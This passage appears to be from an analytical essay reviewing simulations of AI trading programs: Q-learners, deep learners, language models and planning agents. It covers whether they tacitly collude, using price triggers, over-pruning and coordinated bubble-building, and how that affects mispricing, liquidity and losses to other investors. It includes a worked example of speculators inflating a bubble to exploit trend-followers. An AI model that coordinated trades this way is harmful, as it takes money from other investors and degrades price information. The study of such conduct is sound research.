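| Mispricing per unit of news | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Informativeness ratio, σu = 100 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
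| Share of value variance explained, σu = 100 | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| Informativeness ratio, σu = 0.1 | 11.1 million | 8.5 million | 6.3 million |
| Share of value variance explained, σu = 0.1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

For an asset worth 2, the average price is 1.67 under competition and 1.50 under a cartel, so mispricing rises by half. The informativeness ratio falls by 44% at any level of noise, because the cartel's combined order is three quarters of the competitive one and the variance is proportional to the square of the order.

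The last steps towards a full cartel add the most mispricing per unit of extra profit, because mispricing rises in proportion to the cut in orders while most of the extra profit comes from the first cuts. Raising Δ, the share of the cartel's extra profit that traders earn, from 0 to 0.75 adds about 0.08 to mispricing, and raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds another 0.08. The programs earn three quarters of that extra profit, so they cause about half of the mispricing that a full cartel would add.

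Coordination also makes prices less volatile. In the low-noise market, the standard deviation of the price falls from 0.67 under competition to 0.50 under a cartel, although asset values vary equally in both cases. Someone judging the market by volatility alone might think coordination had improved it.

### A price can be wrong and still reveal everything

The same 44% fall in the ratio affects the two markets very differently. At a noise trading risk of 100, the price leaves 13.8% of the variance unexplained, up from 8.3%. Even someone who knows exactly how the speculators trade then estimates the value with a typical error of 0.37 instead of 0.29.

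At a noise trading risk of 0.1, the ratio falls from about 11 million to about 6 million, and the price still explains all but a tiny fraction of the variance. The price is too close to the average by a predictable amount. Under a cartel, the asset's value is always twice as far from the average as the price is, so if the average is 1, a price of 1.50 means a value of 2. Under competition the factor is 1.5, and a price of 1.67 means the same value.

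Anyone with a record of past prices and values could find the right factor by regression, but that factor can go out of date. Someone who learned the competitive factor and did not know that the speculators had since begun to hold back would wrongly infer a value of 1.75 from a price of 1.50.

The low-noise result is therefore an odd kind of inefficiency, because the price contains the information but is not a fair price to trade at. A rational investor who saw a price of 1.50 in time would buy, and enough such buyers would close the gap between price and value. But in the model, only information-insensitive investors respond to the price, and they sell because 1.50 is above the average.

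### What happens to liquidity

Liquidity usually refers to how far an order moves the price. Coordination has almost no effect on this in the main experiments, where price impact stays at 0.002 to within about two parts in ten million.

The inventory measure gives a different answer. After the information-insensitive investors have responded, the market maker is left with a fraction 1 − ξλ of total orders. Putting in the formula for λ gives

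Liquidity = (ξ² + θ) / (θ|1 − ξγ|)

where γ is again the slope of the line that predicts the value from total orders. When the speculators hold back, each unit they order signals more news, so γ rises and measured liquidity falls:

| | Competition | Cartel | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity, σu = 0.1 | 5.0 million | 2.5 million | −50% |
| Liquidity, σu = 100 | 6.6 million | 3.5 million | −48% |
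| Price impact, either market | 0.002 | 0.002 | Almost none |

In the low-noise market, noise traders would have to order five million more units under competition, or 2.5 million more under a cartel, to change the market maker's inventory by one unit. The speculators' typical combined order is only a few hundred units, so no trader would notice the difference.

The measure halves because it partly overlaps with the mispricing measure. The market maker moves the price very slightly from the balancing level towards the best estimate of value, and so takes on a tiny inventory. This inventory grows with the gap between the balancing price and that estimate. When noise is negligible, the inventory response is proportional to mispricing divided by how far the price has moved from the average.

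When noise trading risk is between about 244 and 289, the measure even gives the wrong ranking, with a cartel appearing more liquid than competition. At a risk of 250, the balancing price under a cartel happens to equal the best estimate of value, so the market maker has no reason to hold inventory and measured liquidity is infinite.

The measure has the opposite defect in Kyle's market, which has no information-insensitive investors. The market maker absorbs every order in full, so measured liquidity is always 1, even though price impact rises when the speculators coordinate. This may be one reason Dou and colleagues limit part of their theoretical result on liquidity to markets where ξ is large. Price impact is the better guide to what a trader pays, and the price impact results in the main experiments don't support the claim that coordination makes trading more expensive.

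### The measures in the simulations

Varying the programs' patience gives the clearest evidence on how the measures move with Δ, because it leaves the market itself unchanged. In the low-noise market, Dou and colleagues found that more patience raised mispricing along with Δ and lowered informativeness and liquidity. In the high-noise market, where patience hardly affects Δ, none of the three measures changed much.

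These results are consistent with the equations but add little independent evidence. With a fixed price line and equal orders, Δ and all three measures have to change together because the speculators' combined order determines them all.

The effect of adding speculators is harder to interpret. As their number rose from two to nine, informativeness and liquidity rose and mispricing fell relative to the cartel benchmark, at both noise levels. Dou and colleagues interpret this to mean that coordination weakened and the market became more efficient. But adding speculators also moves the competitive price closer to value, while the cartel price stays the same. A market can therefore move away from the cartel benchmark and still fall further behind the competitive one.

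Figures in the July 2024 draft suggest that this happened. Dou and colleagues inferred that collusion declined in the low-noise market because profit fell from 97% of the cartel's with two speculators to 87% with six. But the competitive profit fell from 89% of the cartel's to 49% over the same range, so Δ was about 0.73 with two speculators and 0.75 with six. In the July 2025 version, Δ declines in this market only from four speculators onwards.

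The same profits imply how far prices were from value:

| Speculators | Mispricing under competition | Mispricing implied by the programs' profit | Added by coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Prices were more informative with six programs than with two, but coordination among the six also caused a larger loss relative to competition. With two programs, the informativeness ratio was about 23% below its competitive level. With six, it was 37% below, and the absolute shortfall was more than twice as large.

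### Larger losses in Kyle's market

In Kyle's market the price already equals the best estimate of value, so nobody can correct it by applying a better factor. Whatever the speculators keep out of the price stays unknown to everyone else. In the earlier example, where the value has a standard deviation of $10 and noise trading risk is 1,000 shares, the effect of moving from competition to a full cartel is:

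| | Two, competing | Ten, competing | Any number, cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uncertainty removed | 67% | 91% | 50% |
| Remaining standard deviation of value | $5.77 | $3.02 | $7.07 |
| Price impact, cents per share | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Noise traders' average loss | $4,710 | $2,870 | $5,000 |

A cartel of informed traders leaves the market as it would be with a single insider, so the benefit of having many informed traders is lost. With two speculators, the unexplained variance is one and a half times as large as it would be under competition. With ten, it is five and a half times as large, because ten competitors would have revealed nearly everything.

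These figures are upper limits on the losses from full coordination in a market where price triggers fail. The simulations at ξ = 5 do not reproduce that market. If the market maker knew how the speculators traded, price impact would rise by 6% with two speculators and by 74% with ten.

### Who pays

Whenever one trader buys a unit, another sells it, so the profits and losses of the four groups add up to zero. Dou and colleagues report each group's average profit or loss per period in their simulations with two speculators and ξ = 500. The last column, calculated from the equations, shows what the information-insensitive investors would have gained or lost if the speculators had competed.

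| Noise trading risk | Two speculators together | Noise traders | Information-insensitive investors | The same investors under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +108 | About 0 | −108 | −98 |
| 100 | +108 | −20 | −88 | −78 |
| 250 | +109 | −125 | +16 | +27 |

The market maker roughly breaks even in all three cases, since it holds almost no inventory.

The noise traders' losses follow from a short calculation. If they order u in total, they earn (v − p)u, and the price contains a term λu that their own order causes. Their orders are unrelated to the asset's value and to the speculators' orders, so everything else averages out and they lose

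λσu²

per period. At a price impact of 0.002, this is 0.00002, 20 and 125 for the three levels of noise, which matches the reported figures.

The speculators' behaviour enters this formula only through λ. As long as λ is fixed, noise traders lose the same amount whether the speculators compete or coordinate. When other people are buying, noise traders pay more on average if they buy and receive more if they sell. They are equally likely to do either, so the two effects cancel out.

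The information-insensitive investors therefore pay for practically all of the extra profit from coordination, about 10 or 11 per period at every noise level in the table. Dou and colleagues, by contrast, say that in the high-noise market the programs earn their supra-competitive profits from both groups. Noise traders do contribute 20 of the total profit of 108, but they would contribute the same 20 under competition.

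In the example of a single asset worth 2, when noise is negligible, these investors lose more under a cartel than under competition because they sell a quarter fewer units but lose 50% more on each. Under competition they sell 333 units at 1.67, losing 0.33 on each and 111 in total. Under a cartel they sell 250 units at 1.50, losing 0.50 on each and 125 in total.

In very noisy markets, the information-insensitive investors profit from the same habit of selling above the average and buying below it. When noise traders push the price up for no reason, the investors sell to them at a good price. With the programs' profits at about 108, these gains outweigh the investors' losses to the speculators once noise trading risk exceeds about 230. At a risk of 250, coordination still reduces the investors' gain from 27 to 16.

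Dou and colleagues cite some evidence on the real counterparts of these investors. A 2024 study by Chen, Peng and Zhou found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly by exploiting the sentiment of retail investors who use technical analysis, and that such investors may make money in noisy conditions. Both findings fit the simulated accounts, but neither is a sign of coordination. In the low-noise market, these investors would lose in either case, 98 to competing speculators and 108 to coordinated ones.

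### An inconsistency in the accounts at ξ = 5

In Dou and colleagues' experiment on the market with few information-insensitive investors, with noise trading risk set at 2, each program earned about 0.54 and noise traders lost 1.08. This would mean that noise traders paid for all of the programs' profits. The researchers call the role of the information-insensitive investors "negligible".

The reported loss of 1.08 does not match the formula. Price impact at ξ = 5 is about 0.2, so noise traders should lose 0.2 × 2², or 0.80. A loss of 1.08 would require a noise trading risk of about 2.3 rather than 2. The market maker again holds too little inventory to account for the difference, so the remaining 0.28 has to come from the information-insensitive investors.

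The reported figure is exactly twice 0.54, so it may reflect an assumption that noise traders were the only losers. The correction changes the conclusion about who pays. The information-insensitive investors contribute about a quarter of the programs' total profit and nearly all of the extra profit from coordination, since competing speculators would have taken only about 0.18 from them.

Noise traders bear the cost in Kyle's market because no one else in it loses money. By the same formula, their loss rises in proportion to price impact, by 6% with two speculators and 74% with ten. In practice, such losses might drive some noise traders out of the market, but the model rules this out by holding noise trading risk fixed.

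### When information is expensive

These comparisons all assume that the speculators have their information however much they earn from it. If traders have to pay for information, higher profits could lead more of them to acquire it, which might offset some of the loss of information from prices.

Pastushkov (2024), in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, simulated a market of 100 traders who learn by trial and error whether to buy a signal that perfectly reveals an asset's next payoff, and what share of their wealth to invest, from 1% to 100%. When the signal was cheap, prices were less efficient than in a market where traders ignored their own effect on the price. When the signal was expensive, prices could be more efficient than in that market.

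The two-speculator example shows one way this can happen. Suppose information costs each trader 60 per period. Two competing speculators would earn an average of 55.6 each, too little to cover the cost, so one would drop out. The other would trade as a monopolist and leave a mispricing of 0.50 per unit of news. If the two speculators instead coordinated at a Δ of 0.75, they would earn 60.8 each, enough for both to stay, and mispricing would be only 0.42.

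This effect can easily be too weak. If information cost 15, only four competing speculators could afford it, and they would reduce mispricing to 0.20. Six speculators who coordinated as closely as the programs in the July 2024 draft could all afford it, with profits of about 18 each, but mispricing would be 0.32. The extra profit would pay for two more researchers to learn what the other four already know. Prices would become more accurate if it paid for information that nobody else had.

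### Who relies on informative prices

A less informative price can make society poorer, which a transfer between groups of traders does not do by itself. This is because people outside the trade also use the price. An investor without private information may treat it as an estimate of an asset's value when deciding how much to hold. A company's managers may look at its share price for information they lack, such as what investors expect of a new line of business.

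Huang and You (2026), in *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, provide evidence on this last use of prices. They cite Chen and co-authors (2007), who found that companies' investment responds more strongly to share prices that contain more private information. Huang and You examine what happened to this link when US mutual funds adopted AI between 2010 and 2023. They count a fund as AI-driven from the quarter it first hired a manager with AI expertise.

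After the funds adopted AI, their trades became better predictors of company earnings one to four quarters ahead and worse predictors of earnings nine to twelve quarters ahead. Share prices of companies with more AI-driven shareholders likewise contained more information about near-term earnings and less about long-term earnings. Investment by these companies also responded less to Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets.

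AI-driven funds might simply choose companies that already fit this pattern. To check, Huang and You looked at companies that gained an AI-driven shareholder only because a fund that already owned their shares adopted AI. They compared these companies with similar ones that had no AI-driven shareholders and found the same pattern in prices and investment. The weaker response of investment to Q suggests that managers found less information in the share price to act on, though it does not prove that the companies invested badly.

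The mutual funds had shifted their attention to short-term information, and the study does not involve coordination among them. It still gives a reason to think that lost information can affect decisions outside the market. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) examines other ways that trading programs can affect efficiency and liquidity.

The simulated assets are poorly suited to showing harm to investment, because a contract close to expiry soon pays out and makes its value public, and companies don't base investment decisions on its price. Coordination in company shares would matter more for investment, since their value may stay hidden for years. It would matter most if noise kept managers from working out what the speculators knew.

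## What other kinds of learning traders do

Most of the losses described so far come from programs that learn with a table of estimated payoffs. A trading firm could instead use a simpler method with no memory, a neural network, a language model or an algorithm that plans several steps ahead. Researchers have tried all of these, and the results differ in direction as well as size.

### Learners without a memory

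The 100 traders that Pastushkov simulated in 2024 used a multi-armed bandit algorithm, one of the simplest learning methods. The algorithm, named after a row of slot machines, keeps one running estimate for each strategy and has no states. Each trader had ten strategies, which combined the choice of whether to buy the signal with one of five shares of wealth to invest. Traders who did not buy the signal forecast the next payoff from the average growth of past payoffs. The traders' restraint made prices less efficient when information was cheap but sometimes more efficient when it was expensive.

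Pastushkov chose bandit algorithms because real traders see neither their rivals' orders nor their intentions, so it is unclear what a useful state would be. Cartea and co-authors had made the same argument in 2022. They used "pseudo-collusion" for traders who reach a cooperative outcome through choices that are not in their individual interest, without using punishment to sustain it. In their simulated market, it appeared only if competing dealers used the same algorithm and started learning at the same time, and it disappeared with five or more competitors. They concluded that regulators need not worry about it. Pastushkov, however, found that it often persisted among 100 traders.

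Market power alone can't explain much restraint in so large a group. Pastushkov's traders buy a fixed number of shares from a seller who accepts any price, so if they all spend less, they get the same shares at a lower price. Suppose there are I equally wealthy, informed traders, and each spends the most profitable amount given what the others spend. By the model's equations, the price would be (I − 1)/I of the payoff, which is half the payoff with two traders but 99% of it with 100. A larger gap between price and payoff has to come from the way the traders learn. One candidate is over-pruning bias, which Dou and colleagues described in detail the following year.

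### Deep learners that trade too much

Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, in *Deep Learning to Trade*, replaced the table with two neural networks. One network, the actor, takes in market data and produces a position. The other, the critic, estimates how much that position will earn. Training moves the critic's estimates towards the actual returns, and the actor's positions towards those with higher estimated returns. Learning from one situation also changes a network's estimates for similar ones, whereas a table treats every situation separately. Each simulation lasted 48,500 trading periods, compared with 20 million or more for the programs of Dou and colleagues.

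The simulated market is also closer to real share trading. Gufler and colleagues estimated investors' demand from the holdings that US institutions reported between 1982 and 2021, and simulated ten stocks, including IBM and Coca-Cola. The price of each stock depends on public company data, such as profitability, and on a hidden part of investors' demand, such as sentiment. Both tend to return to their averages, which makes returns partly predictable. In every period, a trader decides what share of its wealth to hold in one stock rather than in a riskless asset. No trader has private information, so any advantage comes from interpreting public data better.

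The traders see only the company data and the price before any of them trades. Past orders affect neither, so no trader can punish another for what it did earlier. This rules out price triggers, and Gufler and colleagues say it prevents tacit collusion. But a shared learning error doesn't depend on memory of past prices and could still have made the traders hold back. It didn't, probably because they took random positions throughout training and so kept collecting evidence on large ones.

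As a benchmark, the researchers worked out what rational traders would do if they knew how prices form, could deduce the hidden demand from the price, and accounted for the effect of their own orders. Such traders can compress all the public data they need into a single score for the expected return. They invest more when the score is higher or when the same total wealth is split among more traders, and less when each trader is richer.

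The deep learners got all three directions right but the amounts wrong. Compared with a single small trader, five rational traders who together own wealth worth 10% of the stock's market value invest 29 percentage points less of that wealth in the stock, because their orders move the price. Five deep learners cut their share by only 7 points. The results for these five traders are the worst in the study:

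| | Rational traders | Deep learners |
|---|---|---|
| Average return per period | 1.2% | −1.8% |
| Predictable share of the variance of price changes (13.3% without the traders) | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| Share of a temporary supply shock absorbed | 15.1% | −0.5% |
| Change in volatility | −4.6% | −3.1% |

The learners would have done better to leave all their money in the riskless asset.

Part of the problem is what Gufler and colleagues call a learning externality. While one trader is learning, its rivals take random positions that move the price, so its return can fail to reflect the quality of its decision. The trader also gets a misleading impression of the competition, because random rivals are no more likely to buy when the score is high than when it is low. After training, all five traders buy on the same good scores and push the price up further than any of them has learned to expect.

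To measure the damage from rivals' experiments, the researchers compared a learner trained against rivals that had already settled on their strategies with one trained against rivals that were still experimenting. Both then traded against the same opponents. For the five traders in the table, the rivals' experiments lowered returns by about 1.0 percentage point per period. But even the learner trained against settled rivals earned 2.9 points less than the best possible response to them. A single learner with all of the same wealth and no rivals fell 2.2 points short of its benchmark. The externality is therefore a smaller problem than the difficulty of learning to trade well from experience.

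These errors leave prices less efficient than the benchmark because much of the trading is unrelated to future returns and only adds noise to the price. A trader should take the same position in any two situations with the same score, but the five learners' positions varied with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points of their wealth in response to irrelevant differences in the data.

The market was still more efficient with the learners than without them. It also became more efficient when five learners shared the wealth instead of one, with the predictable share of the variance falling from 10.6% to 7.6%, even though their returns got worse. The liquidity result makes the learners look worse than it should, because the number of shares never changed during training. They therefore could not learn that a price fall caused by extra supply reverses in the next period, which the rational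 traders know from the start.

Traders who hold back together leave the price too close to its average and earn more as a result. The deep learners invest too much, partly for the wrong reasons, and earn less. Therefore, prices that reflect information poorly don't by themselves show that traders are coordinating.

### Q-learners and language models in Kyle's market

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used Q-learning programs and language models as informed speculators in Kyle's market. They tested whether punishment explained any restraint they found. They copied a market while it was running, forced one trader in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compared its rival's next orders in the copy and the original. Both markets used the same random draws, so with few exceptions any difference came from the deviation.

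Tran and Yu's Q-learning results fill a gap left by Dou and colleagues, whose runs at ξ = 5 provided little evidence about markets with efficient prices. Tran and Yu's market has no information-insensitive investors, and in the Q-learning runs the market maker keeps re-estimating the price line. Two programs still cut their orders 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. When one program deviated, its rival never reacted, and the deviation was profitable. Programs that considered only current-period profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, ordered even less than a cartel would. Tran and Yu attribute the restraint to over-pruning. It disappeared when they let the programs also update their estimates for orders they had not placed.

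So over-pruning can occur in Kyle's market, although it earns the programs little there. Their reported profits work out to about 6% more than under competition, which is nearly all that two traders can gain when the market maker adjusts the price line. The loss of information is larger. By Kyle's equations, with orders this small the price would reveal about 54% of the variance of the asset's value, compared with 67% under competition.

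With a tenth of the noise, the rival did react to a deviation, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable, so the reaction did not work as a price trigger. Tran and Yu also prove that low noise does not help rational traders sustain a price trigger in Kyle's market.

The language models held back for a different reason. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with about 600 million parameters, by having it trade against copies of itself and making its more profitable orders more likely. In some runs, it learned to order exactly the number that its prompt gave as the asset's value. When noise trading risk was twice the standard deviation of that value, this habit looked just like a cartel:

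| | Order per unit of news |
|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.41 |
| Cartel benchmark | 1.06 |
| Trained language model | 1.00 |

The two copies earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would. But neither reacted when the other deviated, and the model placed the same orders when it was the only informed trader. With half the noise, the competitive order would be 0.71, and the same orders would look far more aggressive than competitive ones.

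Language models that had no training in the market also adjusted too little to noise. When noise trading risk quadrupled, the competitive order quadrupled too, but two copies of the larger Qwen3-8B raised their orders only from 0.80 to 0.93 per unit of news. Their orders therefore looked extremely competitive in the quiet market and more restrained than a cartel's in the noisy one. GPT-5.5, which reasoned before answering, placed nearly competitive orders in both markets.

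Another rule can produce the cartel's order by accident. A trader following it assumes that its only rival will trade like a monopolist, and picks the best reply. When the average value is zero, that reply is v/(4λ), which is half of a monopolist's order and therefore a cartel member's share. This match occurs only with two traders, because with three, a trader that assumes both rivals will trade like monopolists orders nothing.

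None of the untrained language models punished a deviation by trading more aggressively, even when they could see each other's orders. The test could have detected such punishment, since models that Tran and Yu had instructed to punish did react. When the instructed models saw only total orders, noise caused so many false alarms that deviating was profitable, as the theory of price triggers predicts for Kyle's market.

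Whether training can teach a language model to punish seems to depend on its rivals. Tran and Yu examined this mainly in the market for goods that Calvano and colleagues used:

- Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high but never to punish a price cut.
- Against a rival that kept undercutting it, the model learned to match each cut.

Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both pairs earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Only the second pair could punish a cut, and a 10% cut lost money in just four of nine training runs.

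The language model never learned to start a costly price war when a rival undercut it, although doing so would have deterred the rival and earned more. In each run it tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities. Q-learning programs try every price, and 49 of 50 found this strategy, though they had 30 times as much experience. A language model starts training with strong tendencies, which make it faster to train but leave many strategies almost untried. The trained models had at most four billion parameters, and larger ones may well explore more. GPT-5.2 matched price cuts in full without training in this market, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

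What the models write is a poor guide to whether they coordinate. Qwen3-8B traders that could send one message per period proposed acting together in about four fifths of their messages, but none made a threat or responded to a deviation. Communication mattered more in a 2025 experiment with simulated auctions, described in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, where messages between sellers increased their tendency to collude by an amount that varied by model.

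The type of program also affects how well investors coordinate when there is a risk of a run on a fund. In a simulated mutual fund whose investors choose whether to withdraw their money, Q-learning investors coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund's assets might default. Language-model investors considered how the others should behave in equilibrium, but their beliefs differed, which made coordination weaker and the outcome harder to predict.

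Language models may also lose money to another trader's strategy. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, had them trade with each other in a simulated auction market. The models gave recent prices extra weight and expected trends to continue. They also showed the disposition effect, selling winning investments too early and keeping losing ones too long. In other experiments, however, language models produced smaller bubbles than people do, and newer reasoning models traded close to an asset's underlying value. If some traders do follow trends, a program that can plan ahead could profit from them.

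### How planning changes what a program can learn

The programs of Dou and colleagues use what Goldstein calls reactive Q-learning, which responds to past outcomes. Goldstein contrasts it with "AI planning" or "coupled Q-learning", which adds structure to help the algorithm anticipate how events will unfold.

Planning matters most when a profit depends on several steps in a row. Suppose a program buys an asset, holds it for a period and sells it at a profit in the next. With a forgetting rate of 0.01, a table-based program first credits the sale with 1% of that profit. On a later occasion, it passes about 1% of that credit back to the decision to hold, and later still about 1% of that to the purchase, which is about a millionth of the profit. The program therefore needs a great many repetitions to learn the whole sequence. A program that can predict how its order will move the price, and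 how others will respond, can evaluate the sequence before trying it.

In the main simulations of Dou and colleagues, traders had little to plan because each asset expired after one period. A follow-up study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji adds a market in which today's trades change tomorrow's opportunities. Dou (2026) describes this market in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. A few informed speculators trade alongside two other groups. Positive-feedback investors, or trend-followers, buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Constrained arbitrageurs trade against a price that is too high or too low, but can't take large enough positions to correct it.

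### How speculators build a bubble and leave it

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how speculators can exploit such a market. An asset is worth $100 and pays that amount at date 4. Arbitrageurs sell 100 units for every dollar the price is above $100. Trend-followers hold 120 units for every dollar the price rose between the previous two dates. Two speculators, A and B, both know the asset's value.

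1. At date 1, A and B buy 100 units each, which raises the price to $102.
2. At date 2, the trend-followers respond to the $2 rise by buying 240 units. If the speculators hold on to their units, the price reaches $104.40.
3. At date 3, the latest rise of $2.40 brings the trend-followers' holdings to 288 units. The speculators sell everything, and the price falls to $102.88.
4. At date 4, the asset pays $100.

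Each speculator earns $88 on an asset that was never worth more than $100. Either could earn more by selling at date 2, while the other is still supporting the price:

| | B holds until date 3 | B sells at date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A holds until date 3 | A earns $88, B earns $88 | A loses $32, B earns $140 |
| A sells at date 2 | A earns $140, B loses $32 | A earns $40, B earns $40 |

Each speculator earns more by selling early, whatever the other does. Two speculators who traded only one asset would both sell at date 2, and the price would peak at $102.40.

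Dou calls this kind of temptation time inconsistency and identifies it as the first obstacle to coordination. A plan that suits all the speculators at the start stops being in their individual interest once a large bubble has formed. The second obstacle is that deviations are hard to penalise if no large bubble appears. A plausible reason is that speculators can punish a rival by selling heavily, which does little harm when the price is already close to the asset's value.

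In the example, repeated trading can remove the incentive to sell early. Selling first earns a speculator an extra $52 once. If both speculators then sell early on the next two assets, each loses $48 per asset, or about $89 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. That loss is enough to deter an early sale if the speculators can detect one from the price. They can here, because one early sale lowers the price at date 2 by $1.

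The scheme depends on the arbitrageurs' limits. If they sold ten times as many units for each dollar of overpricing, the speculators' purchases would raise the price by only $0.20, and the trend-followers would buy only 24 units. The speculators would lose about $18 each even if they sold their holdings at date 2. In this example, speculators who buy and then sell out at date 2 profit only if the trend-followers buy more units per dollar of price rise than the arbitrageurs sell per dollar of overpricing.

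### What the planning programs did

In the simulations, the planning programs discovered this kind of strategy without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they traded aggressively together to create a bubble and then sold together. They also did the reverse, pushing the price below the asset's value and then buying back. Dou says that they relied on "compounded price-trigger rules". Goldstein also compares the mechanism to the first study's price triggers, but says that coordinating on a whole price path takes more than a trigger.

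In Goldstein's one example of this result, the asset's value rises, the programs push the price above it, and then they wind down their positions until the price returns to the new value. Reactive Q-learning programs did not behave this way, which suggests that the behavior depends on planning. Goldstein gives no figures for the programs' profits or for how often they reach this outcome.

Overshooting alone would not prove that the programs coordinate. In a 1990 model by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, speculators act independently, but those who receive good news early buy more than the news justifies because they expect trend-followers to buy after them. Suppose trend-followers buy half as many units for each dollar the price rises as other investors sell for each dollar of overpricing. News worth $1 then raises the price by $2. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive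 Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2012) extends this model and includes a case in which informed speculators make prices more stable.

When trend-following is that weak, coordination would reduce the overshooting. A single speculator who bought before the news and sold everything once it was public would drive the price up by $1 at first and by $1.50 at the peak, because buying more would make its own purchases too expensive. This fits Dou's condition that trend-following must be strong for the programs to converge on destabilising strategies. It also means that the programs must be compared with competing speculators, and Goldstein reports that the planning programs' path differs from the non-collusive one.

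Planning programs distort prices in almost the opposite way from table-based programs. Table-based programs coordinate by trading less than competitors would, so the price stops short of the asset's value and becomes less volatile. Planning programs coordinate by trading more at first, so the price rises or falls past the value and then reverses, which makes it more volatile. Someone who estimated the value from the price would adjust their estimate too little in a market with table-based programs and too much at the peak of a bubble in a market with planning programs.

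The losses also fall on different investors. In the worked example, the trend-followers lose about $1,194 if both speculators hold until date 3. The speculators, who started the bubble, together receive only $176 of that. The other $1,018 goes to the arbitrageurs, who sell to the trend-followers at inflated prices.

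## How far the simulations carry over to real markets

Everything known about price triggers and over-pruning among informed traders comes from theory and simulation. Whether either would occur in real markets depends on how many traders share the same news, how similar their programs are, how long the programs can train, and how precise their information about an asset's value is.

### More speculators with the same news

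Prices improved in the simulations of Dou and colleagues as the number of speculators rose from two to nine, but the gap to the competitive price can still widen. With a fixed price line and equal orders, the equations give this mispricing per unit of news:

| Speculators | Competition | Δ = 0.25 | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
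| 9 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Nine speculators at a Δ of 0.75 leave less mispricing than two who compete. But coordination among nine speculators adds as much mispricing at a Δ of only about 0.37 as coordination between two adds at 0.75.

Coordination depends on how many traders have the same news, and that number may be far smaller than the number of firms in the market. In an undated Wharton interview, *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein lists concentrated AI technology and a monopoly of data among the conditions that make coordination easier.

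The simulations also give the programs help that a real market would not. A program isn't told how many rivals it has, but its list of possible orders depends on that number. For an asset worth one unit more than average, the list runs from about 121 to 171 units with two speculators and from about 26 to 52 with nine. If nine programs used the list for two, they would push the price more than twice as far from average as the asset's value, and all of them would lose money. A real trading desk would have to start with a much wider list and find the useful part itself.

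The lists also make profits hard to interpret. Six programs that picked orders at random would score a Δ of about 0.73, and the six trained programs in the July 2024 draft scored about 0.75. Only a shock or deviation test could show whether the trained programs had learned to restrain each other. The tests in the main text of the July 2025 paper use two programs rather than six.

In real markets, new traders also arrive after the others have settled. Suppose two programs each order 146 units, and a third trader joins and calculates that its most profitable order is 104 units. The newcomer earns about 22 and cuts the others' profits from 61 to 30 each. Mispricing falls from 0.42 to 0.21, below the 0.25 that three competing traders would leave, because the first two learned their orders in a market with less competition. Those two would then have to relearn, and the simulations don't show whether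 they would settle on restraint again, because all the simulated programs start together.

### Programs that learn at different rates

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) similarly object that existing evidence on price-setting programs often relies on long training and on players with identical settings.

Dou and colleagues tested unequal forgetting rates in their March 2025 draft. In the low-noise market both programs earned about the same, but in the high-noise market the one with the lower rate earned more. Each entry below is the Δ that a program earned for itself:

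| Own forgetting rate | Rival at 0.1 | Rival at 0.01 | Rival at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A Δ above 1 means that a program earned more than a cartel member would, at its rival's expense.

Two programs need similar settings to share the gains, but prices become less informative even when only one program learns badly. If one has a learning rate of 0.1 and the other 0.001, their average Δ is 0.65, which implies a mispricing of roughly 0.40 per unit of news. That is closer to the 0.43 implied when both use 0.1 than to the 0.35 when both use 0.001.

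These programs still differ in only one number, since they use the same algorithm, see the same information and choose from the same list of orders. A trader that calculates its best order would affect prices more. If both traders order 140 units, mispricing is 0.44. If one switches to its best reply, 180 units, mispricing falls to 0.36, which removes three quarters of its excess over the competitive level.

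### Whether anyone would upgrade first

Dou and colleagues think a speculator is unlikely to seek an advantage by replacing a program that has a high forgetting rate with one that has a lower rate, even though the lower-rate program earns more in the table. Rivals would respond by upgrading too, they argue, until hardly anyone made extra profits.

The numbers support the first step of this argument. If both firms' programs use a rate of 0.01, a firm that switches to 0.001 raises its Δ from 0.7 to 0.8, but once its rival follows, both firms' Δ falls to 0.2. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the firm would have to stay ahead of its rival for almost 19 years for the switch to be worthwhile.

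The rival would also have a good chance of noticing, because its average profit would fall by about 6%. Despite the noise, it could detect a drop of that size in roughly 300 trades if nothing else in the market changed. In a real market, something else usually does change, and the rival might attribute the drop to that instead.

The weaker assumption is that a firm can keep its rivals from upgrading by not upgrading itself. Trading firms upgrade their software for many reasons, such as to use it in other markets. If a rival is going to upgrade anyway, a firm that waits only loses the temporary advantage of upgrading. A developer who tests forgetting rates on recorded market data would also tend to pick the lowest one, because rivals in recorded data cannot retaliate.

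Programs did avoid this race in the experiment where a second layer of learning chose the forgetting rate. But Dou and colleagues required the chosen rates to stay the same for 100,000 rounds of ten million trading periods each, so each session lasted at least a trillion periods. At one trade per millisecond during US stock market hours, that would take about 170 years. I don't expect firms to learn this patience by trial and error, though their managers could reason their way to it.

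### Millions of periods of practice

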